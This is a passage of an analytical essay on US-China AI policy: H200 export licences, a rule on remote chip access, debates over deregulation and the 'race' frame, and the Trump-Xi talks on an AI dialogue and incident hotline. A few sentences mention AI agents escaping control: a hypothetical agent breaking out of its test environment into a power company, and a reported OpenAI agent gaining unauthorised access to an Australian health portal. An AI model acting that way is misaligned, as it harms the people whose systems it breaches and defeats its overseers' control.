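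The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* reported, citing three people with knowledge of the matter, that the head of the export bureau, Jeffrey Kessler, had pressed his staff to work faster on approving the sales. Yet *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) reported that deliveries were still negligible in July 2026. The first reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but that most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

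By November about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, did not say why, or whether the halt was permanent.

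The chips in Hong Kong could perform roughly 590 exaflops at 16-bit precision. That is more than a quarter of the AI computing capacity that China officially reported in June, if officials measured it at the same precision. The government kept these chips out even though Chinese companies badly wanted more computing power.

Chinese leaders seem willing to slow their own companies now to build a chip industry that no foreign government can cut off. A government that thought it was in a close race to AGI would be unlikely to do this. The choice also fits a long contest for technological strength, in which losing a few months matters less than depending on a rival.

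The episode also complicates the argument about American controls. Jensen Huang, who resigned as Nvidia's chief executive in November 2026, had argued for years that the United States should sell to China. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that in April he called giving up the Chinese market "a disservice to our country". But relaxing the controls did not restore that market. The refusal of the H200 could mean that the earlier controls had persuaded Beijing never to depend on American chips again, or that Beijing had wanted independence all along.

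### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could often get round the ban on buying the best American chips by renting them in another country. Megaspeed supplied computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, including some in Malaysia. Mike Lawler, a Republican congressman, called cloud access "a real tool to sidestep" the controls, and the House passed his bill to close the gap.

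Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing power to companies with headquarters in China or certain other countries. The threshold is a combined score of 12 million, using the same measure as the chip limits, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H100s or H200s. DeepSeek said it trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which would have scored more than two and a half times the limit. A customer just below the limit could still hold about 34 copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro on H200s, at 8 bits per parameter, but would have far too few chips to train its successor.

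The bureau tried to anticipate evasion. If data centres are networked to work as one, it counts their chips together, so an operator can't avoid the restriction by splitting chips between buildings. An operator also needs a licence if it starts serving Chinese customers on this scale after buying the chips. The restriction doesn't cover recommendation systems for shops and social media, which probably exempts a large share of TikTok's computing.

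Data centres that were already serving such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". Officials will decide case by case, so this is not a complete ban. The bureau is accepting public comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the details.

A second part of the rule requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees an unusually high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt as long as exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). The exemption makes sense if American companies are easier to supervise. It also gives their data centres in these countries an advantage over local competitors, which suits the US government's aim of getting the world to use American technology.

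The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions. A ban on buying chips does little good if the same company can rent them in another country. Unusually, the document adds that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. One expert at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan he had never seen the bureau issue a rule it hadn't written. Rivalry between departments, the Megaspeed affair and pressure from Congress all help explain the rule's timing.

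### Slower, but more self-reliant

Tencent warned that its next model would take longer, and Alibaba lowered its growth target. These statements are some of the best evidence that controls have slowed Chinese AI, because executives have good reason not to frighten investors, though they may also like to blame foreigners for bad news.

Critics of the controls, including Graylin, point instead to the shrinking gap between the two countries' models. But nobody can know how Chinese companies would have done with unlimited chips. They might have caught up completely, or used the extra computing power for consumer products such as food-delivery assistants and remained as far behind as they are now. The narrower gap shows that the controls did not keep China far behind, but not that they had no effect.

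The controls were also never complete. The Congressional Research Service lists several parts of the supply chain that stayed open, including some advanced chips and tools, open-source technology and computing in third countries. DeepSeek's early success is weak evidence of how a ban on H800s would have affected it, because it trained on chips that were legal when Nvidia sold them. Supporters can fairly say that the controls have not been properly tested. But they could say the same after every new loophole, so at some point the difficulty of enforcement has to count against the controls.

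The controls seem to have advanced China's self-reliance mainly by changing what Chinese companies buy. China's government was already funding a domestic chip industry in 2014, long before the AI controls, but demand for the country's more advanced chips and chipmaking equipment was weak, according to CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*. After 2022 Chinese companies began buying more domestic products. CSIS attributes the change to the controls, while acknowledging that comprehensive data don't exist. This is plausible, since a company that can buy Nvidia's chips has little reason to use an inferior product, whatever the government wants. Chipmakers also find it hard to improve without demanding customers.

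By August 2026, domestic chips led the Chinese market, although they still lagged American chips and Chinese makers could not produce enough of them. The controls have therefore probably weakened China's AI companies for now, and will probably strengthen its chip companies later.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends partly on what kind of race one expects. If AGI will arrive within a few years and give its owner a lasting advantage, slowing China now is worth it even if China has a stronger chip industry in 2035 as a result. If the contest will last for decades, it may be better to keep Chinese companies dependent on American suppliers and retain the power to cut them off in a crisis. The race frame matters here, although it did not create the controls, because people who expect AGI soon will accept much greater long-term disadvantages.

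Graylin also says the chip shortage pushed Chinese developers towards efficiency. It probably did contribute to some of DeepSeek's methods, but American companies can copy those methods, so both countries benefit.

### Regulation at home

The race frame is easier to find in domestic policy. Biden's 2023 order required the developers of the most powerful models to share the results of safety tests with the government. Trump revoked it, then asked for a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", published in July 2025, told agencies to look for regulations that hinder AI and to consider a state's AI rules when deciding where to send federal AI money.

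Besides removing rules, the plan called for government testing of leading models for national security risks, research on understanding and controlling AI, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone might use to make a dangerous virus. The plan evidently treated some safety measures as compatible with winning the race.

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. Supporters warned that without it the United States would lose the AI race to China. Senator Ted Cruz said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation, not saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". In July the Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. Then, in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

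Opponents of California's SB 1047 had made the same argument about China the year before. The bill covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have required their developers to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. His stated reason, which had little to do with China, was that the bill regulated models by size and cost, when a small model could be just as dangerous in the wrong setting. A year later he signed a milder law, SB 53, which requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

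The race frame is less powerful than some critics think. It has given opponents of regulation a patriotic argument and may have persuaded some politicians, but those opponents have still lost important votes, including on the ban on state laws, and California has an AI safety law. Companies would also have opposed many AI laws without the race frame, to save money and avoid lawsuits.

### Whether deregulation helps to win

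In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, who teaches law at Peking University, leaves aside whether the race is real. He accepts that countries want to protect their security and asks whether giving up safety rules helps them do it. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the idea that it helps, and says this idea depends on three assumptions.

The first is that a lead won by moving fast will last. Abiri points out that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. Test scores are a poor measure of strategic advantage, and the gap measured in months has not kept closing at that rate. But he is right that the lead is short, and a country that gives up a safeguard may go without it long after a lead of a few months has ended.

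The second assumption is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri argues that clear rules can speed it up by reducing uncertainty, and gives environmental standards some of the credit for Tesla and BYD. That is too much credit, since both companies also depended on cheaper batteries and large subsidies. As he notes, much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and one review he cites found generally small effects on competitiveness. This supports the more modest claim that well-designed AI rules might do little harm, though the effects could be different in an industry that releases new models every few months.

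Finally, the sacrifice has to make the country safer overall. Abiri thinks it makes the country less safe. In the near term it leaves people exposed to cyberattacks and mass disinformation. In the medium term it could put biological weapons within reach of small groups. If AGI arrives, competing countries could deploy systems that nobody can control. Chinese restraint would not remove these dangers, because an American model could still help a terrorist in the United States.

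A serious counterargument is that if the best public American model is only about three months ahead, a three-month safety review could use up the whole lead. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Fifty different state laws could also be particularly hard for a small company to follow.

A company's engineers can work on the next model while officials test the current one, so a three-month review before each release would put every release three months behind, but the delay wouldn't grow. It would grow if the company needed money from each release to pay for the next training run, or if reviews took longer as models improved. Nobody seems to have measured whether lighter regulation since 2025 has sped up American AI progress.

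### China's binding rules

Chinese AI companies face more national rules than American ones. China began regulating recommendation algorithms in 2022, added rules on deepfakes and other synthetic media in January 2023, and brought its Interim Measures for generative AI into force in August 2023. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content.

Under China's 2023 measures, a company that offers generative AI to the public may have to register its algorithm and pass a security assessment, and its output must reflect "core socialist values". The first draft was stricter, but the government dropped a general licensing requirement and a clause that would have made companies guarantee that their models' output was true, which no developer could do. Reuters called the final version "far less onerous". The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang thinks this leniency is strategic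 and may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage.

Abiri sees this as a Chinese version of the Regulation Sacrifice, but the evidence is thin. The government gave up one demand that was impossible to meet and another that was burdensome, but kept registration, security assessments and political controls. It may also have softened the draft to help a weak economy, without considering the United States. Singer and Sheehan showed that Chinese policy has moved back and forth between growth and control since 2017, which a government that cared only about speed would not do.

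Chinese companies have stayed within months of the best American models under these rules, which undermines the claim that any binding rule would let China win. Graylin calls the Chinese industry one of the most heavily regulated in the world, and thinks sensible rules would not slow the United States either.

Still, the Chinese rules are a poor template for what most American safety advocates want. They apply mainly to services for the public, so a company can train a dangerous model and use it internally without the same checks. Much of the effort goes into preventing political criticism, so a model can pass a test on Party history and still help someone attack a power station. The rules do show that Beijing will accept delays and other burdens for something it values, and that its first priority has been political control.

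### What attention to AGI may crowd out

Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, objects more broadly to US priorities. He thinks the United States is chasing AGI while China puts ordinary AI to work, and notes that China accounts for 54% of the world's new industrial robots. He says American workers are more exposed to AI than Chinese workers (over 60%, compared with about 40%, in World Bank data), yet the US government has no plan for workers displaced by AI.

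Some of his evidence is weaker than it looks. He says China leads in 66 of 74 critical technologies, but that ranking is based on influential research papers, so it doesn't measure how widely the technologies are used. He blames AI for part of the fall in American job openings since 2022, but higher interest rates also discouraged hiring. And he is wrong that the American action plan doesn't mention China, since it has a section on countering Chinese influence in international bodies.

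Graylin's military example is better. Approving a model for use with classified American data can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that American forces planned their operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was then 20 months old. If so, a three-month lead in the laboratory did little to help those forces. He adds that Chinese agencies face fewer delays, but Chinese military experts have complained about the lack of testing standards, so some of that speed may come from skipping checks.

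Graylin explains the mistake with the stag hunt, a game in which hunting the stag normally requires cooperation. He casts the United States as a hunter who chases the stag, superintelligence, alone while China catches hares. The comparison doesn't quite fit, because people who want to race to superintelligence think they can build it without China's help. They would say he has assumed they must fail.

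It is also hard to show that the pursuit of AGI has crowded out anything. Most of the money comes from private companies, which would not have spent it on retraining workers. A data centre built in the hope of reaching AGI can run hospital software in the meantime. The action plan has sections on AI adoption and workers, although Washington has clearly spent more political effort on chips.

Attention to AGI can help safety. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, which worries about human extinction, co-sponsored SB 1047. If politicians thought AI was ordinary office software, they would have less reason to have it tested for catastrophic risks. The attention does harm when it persuades people there is no time for tests, and that depends on what they believe about the race as well as about AGI.

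### Controls without a race to AGI

Graylin would limit export controls to genuine military threats and to chemical, biological, nuclear and similar dangers. He accepts that controls serve legitimate purposes, and that officials may know things the public doesn't. He also writes that controls might gain time in a war even if they can't preserve American dominance.

Supporters of broader controls can cite those concessions. The PLA has asked suppliers for American chips and uses models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and other civilian companies. A rule that lets civilian companies buy American chips freely would therefore help the armed forces too, even if China's government had no interest in AGI. The United States also could not wait until China announced a race to protect its lead in chips, because chip factories take years to build and China could change its mind about AGI much faster than the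 United States could rebuild that lead.

The case for investment doesn't depend on AGI either. If Jeffrey Ding is right that countries gain most by spreading a technology widely, the United States will need a lot of computing power to run AI across its economy. But a company that expects AGI may build far more than its ordinary customers will pay for, and the excess could sit idle, as some data centres in China have.

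The military argument for export controls also has limits. One PLA laboratory wanted only 16 H100s, and 22 H200s can hold a copy of a leading Chinese model. Export controls are unlikely to keep such small quantities from the PLA. They work much better against training runs that need thousands of chips and services with millions of users. Broad controls can slow the development of models that the PLA later downloads, but much of the harm falls on Chinese hospitals and factories that use the same models.

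## What the two governments have agreed and refused in talks

Presidents Trump and Xi met for an hour in Shenzhen in the same week that Washington moved to stop Chinese companies from renting large numbers of American chips. According to the American account, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. The chip rule is stronger evidence of what a government wants than the agreement is, because the rule costs American chipmakers sales, while the agreement has so far not required either side to give anything up. But the talks show which dangers the two governments admit to sharing and which subjects they avoid.

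### From nuclear weapons to "super intelligence"

On 16 November 2024, at a summit in Lima, Xi and President Biden affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this. The United States had made a similar promise on its own in 2022, and American officials had been urging China to match it. Officials from the two countries had also discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, and each had backed the other's UN resolution on AI.

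The understanding covers the decision to launch, but not the software used to warn a leader that an attack has begun. A president with ten minutes to respond to an AI system's false alarm would still be in control in the sense Biden and Xi agreed on. Neither government offered the other a way to check its compliance.

Trump and Xi held their first meeting of 2026 in Beijing in May. In *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank in Washington, found few major new deals and expected future talks to manage tensions without resolving the core conflicts. Fudan University (2026), in Shanghai, was more hopeful and thought the summit had helped bring AI into a "more pragmatic framework" for talks. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were unsure how promising the new channels for dialogue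 were.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held detailed talks on AI in September, just before Xi's visit to Washington, and agreed on a formal dialogue and an emergency hotline. Bessent wanted the two countries to share an understanding of the main risks, including AI agents that escape control and attacks by non-state groups, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (2026).

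At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. Sputnik's Chinese-language service (2026), run by a Russian state news agency, reports that Trump agreed they should keep talking because AI concerned humanity's future. But *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

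On 10 November Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that the plan included no commitment to slow AI development. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and they expect to meet again in Miami in December.

### Two accounts of the same meetings

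In September the White House published almost the same sentences about AI as China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs did in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), so officials had probably agreed on the wording. The November accounts have much less in common.

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology, September | Both leaders agreed to call it "super intelligence" (SI) | "AI" throughout |
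| Dialogue, September | To exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange "by November" | The same purpose, with the next exchange "in November" |
| Incidents, September | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |
| Human control, November | Humans involved in military decisions that use AI | AI "always remains under human control", with no mention of military use |

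Only the Americans report an agreement to call AI "super intelligence". Trump, whose government has adopted the term, wrote after the September dinner that Xi "seemed to like" it, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). If Xi did agree, his government hasn't adopted the term. In Xinhua's account of the Shenzhen meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi talks about AI and Trump about "super intelligence".

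BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen and shared a strong interest in it, but didn't define it. Trump uses the term for all AI, so they may have been talking about AI in general. A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" is therefore not evidence that the two governments are negotiating about machines far beyond human ability.

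It is unclear what the "minimum guardrails" in that headline are. BigGo Finance collects news from other outlets, and Xinhua doesn't mention any guardrails. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions unspecified "other safeguards" on the military use of AI, which may be the same thing. If Trump did accept a minimum standard, he had moved some way from his September position.

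The military agreement is better documented, but the public account comes from Bessent, who described it on television the next day. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, then that both sides had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a target, but the second would allow a general to order an attack and leave thousands of such choices to machines. People ordered the American campaign against Iran, so all of it, including the strike on the school in Minab, would have met the second version.

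The second version would also require little change from China, since the PLA already insists publicly that commanders have the final say. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

Xinhua's omission doesn't show that Xi refused, because its report is short and "human control" could include weapons. But China published the 2024 nuclear understanding. When only one government has announced an agreement, the other can easily deny it later. PLA officers also have no public instruction from Xi to follow.

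The Chinese government also describes the overall relationship with a different emphasis. In May, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) said the two countries would build ties on "fairness and reciprocity". The Chinese list from September puts "respect" first. Wang Qi's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) reported the explanation of the foreign minister, Wang Yi, that respect includes each side's core interests and that fairness means "not pursuing unilateral absolute advantages". This definition of fairness is hard to reconcile with the American aim of unchallenged dominance in AI, or with Xi's instructions to the Politburo about winning.

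### Whether the dialogue has met

China's commerce ministry said the two sides held their first dialogue on AI during the September trade talks, a few days before Trump and Xi formally established it, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two governments had already met on AI in Geneva in 2024.

The second round was due in November. Bessent had said that senior officials would meet in Shenzhen, and the two presidents did discuss AI there, but neither government seems to have announced a separate session. Abiri (2026) suggested in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* that the talks cover what developers must do before they release a system. When Caixin published his article on 24 November, it still described the next round as scheduled for that month.

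China has decided to count the AI dialogue as part of the trade talks, which finance and trade officials run. These officials can discuss rogue agents and model testing, but they don't command the forces that would use military AI. The two armed forces have promised a separate memorandum on communicating in a crisis "as soon as possible". Including AI in the trade talks also ties AI safety to the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, so the AI talks could stop if the truce collapses. But both governments want the trade talks to continue, so AI gets regular attention from senior officials who might otherwise have no reason to meet about it.

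The hotline for incidents is the most practical result so far. If an American company's AI agent escaped its test environment and broke into a Chinese power company, officials in Beijing could easily mistake this for an attack by the US government. A quick warning from Washington might prevent retaliation, which would benefit both sides even if they were racing as hard as they could.

But the two governments haven't said what counts as an incident. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, reported that the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threaten national security. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear what each side would have to tell the other. A week after Bessent's speech, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds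 Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

A hotline between governments also depends on companies first reporting incidents to their own governments. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a health portal run by the government of Australia, a close American ally. The Australian government heard about the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A three-month delay like this would make a hotline with China useless.

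### China's proposals for the rest of the world

China would like many countries to take part in much of this discussion. In October 2023 Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, in which China called for equal rights to develop AI and opposed exclusive groups of countries. In July 2025, three days after the Trump administration published "Winning the AI Race", China's government released an action plan for global AI governance. The plan covers shared infrastructure, open-source technology, data, common standards, risk assessment and help for developing countries, and gives the United Nations a central role.

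Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization on the same day, warning that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. China has since founded the organization in Shanghai. China also formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mostly poorer ones, at the conference there in July 2026, according to Asia Times (2026).

These proposals can be read as a sincere attempt to agree on shared rules. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety in Britain in 2023, and its AI companies already follow binding national rules. Its leaders have spoken similarly about human control for years, to both domestic and foreign audiences. China also has good reason to fear an AI accident, whoever causes it.

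The other reading is that China wants influence. An organisation in Shanghai gives it a say over the agenda, and countries that accept Chinese help with data centres and training are likely to use Chinese models. An international consensus against "exclusive" technology groups would put pressure on the United States over its chip controls. Poorer countries may still benefit, since the American government has offered them little say in how AI develops.

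Both readings can be true, as they were of the institutions the United States helped to found after 1945. It would be more revealing if China accepted a rule limiting its own armed forces or leading companies. In September 2024, about 60 countries, including the United States, supported a non-binding document on military AI in Seoul. China sent a delegation but didn't endorse the document. In its own global proposals, China asks others to share technology but offers no binding limit on the power or military use of Chinese models.

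The United States refuses to negotiate in this setting. Stan quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, as saying that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme of control". Washington has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. The United States has the advantage in direct talks because it is the stronger of the two powers in AI, while in a body of many countries China can count on support from governments that resent being left out. Each government therefore prefers the setting that favors it, whether or not it cares about safety.

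### Who would gain from a slowdown

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for stricter regulation to pace development of the most advanced AI. He argued that this would require the United States to cooperate with China, but that China must not become the dominant AI power. Chinese leaders and state-backed media dismissed his warnings as "fearmongering" designed to give the United States an advantage, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Trump, by contrast, called fears about human extinction a "sick conspiracy" to help China.

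Chinese critics feared a pause by both countries, which today would preserve the United States' three-month lead in models and its much larger lead in computing power. Trump feared that only American companies would pause, which could let Chinese ones catch up. Both fears are reasonable, but only Trump's would disappear if each side could verify that the other had paused.

Amodei gave the Chinese critics some grounds for suspicion. He wants tighter chip controls on China, so his policies together would slow both countries while keeping China short of chips. This doesn't make his warnings insincere, since a pause would also cost Anthropic money. But Chinese officials would need an offer that didn't require China to stay behind.

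Chinese commentators have also been suspicious of the talks. Before the September summit, Asia Times reported, they said Washington wanted to discuss AI because it feared that China was gaining the upper hand. They expected more American controls and thought these would only push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency. The timing gives some support to their view of Washington's motive, because news of the planned talks came in July, as Moonshot's Kimi K3 was alarming American officials. Bessent has since said that American laboratories must stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. However, fear of a rival's models is also a genuine reason to want talks about safety.

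China had softened its tone by the end of the September summit. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported that China welcomed the dialogue. Xi's and Trump's governments now both support talking about AI risks, but neither supports a slowdown. CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* (2026) cites analysts who think the resulting race could drive humanity "off a cliff". Distrust is only part of the obstacle to a slowdown, because both governments would want the economic benefits of faster AI even if they trusted each other.

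### Chips, inspections and limits

Neither side has made chips part of the AI safety talks. Bessent said that Trump had taken a "very firm line" in Shenzhen and that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy. A week earlier, China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) had argued that the United States was contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports. The two policies are compatible, as Western countries showed during the Cold War when they kept advanced technology from the Soviet Union for decades while negotiating with it. But the editorial identifies a weakness, which is that China gets little in return for helping with the risks that worry Washington.

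None of the eight outcomes on the Chinese list mentions the protection of intellectual property either. Asia Times had expected it to be a leading subject in September, after American complaints that Chinese companies were copying American models.

The Cold War also shows that countries can negotiate during an arms race. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a hotline in 1963. In 1971 they agreed to warn each other about accidents that might set off a nuclear weapon, and in 1972 they froze the number of launchers for long-range missiles. Both went on building warheads, because the freeze didn't limit how many each missile could carry. Talks between the United States and China therefore don't rule out an arms race between them, though they do weaken the claim that rivals in a race can't agree on anything.

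The United States and the Soviet Union could agree to limit missile launchers partly because satellites could count silos. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their images can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Researchers have suggested inspections and chips that record how their owners use them. Each government would then have to let its rival's inspectors near some of its most valuable machines. Verifying that a human approved a drone's target would be even harder, because an army could remove that step with a software update after the inspectors had left.

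Even with good inspections, the two governments would have to decide how much AI each could have. In 1922 the United States, Britain and Japan limited their largest warships in the ratio 5:5:3. Many Japanese officers resented the lower figure, and Japan left the system in the 1930s. A cap on AI computing at today's levels would give the United States several times China's share, which Beijing would probably reject as a permanent disadvantage. An equal cap would require American companies to switch off most of their extra capacity or wait while China caught up. Neither government has said anything in public to suggest that it would accept the other's version.
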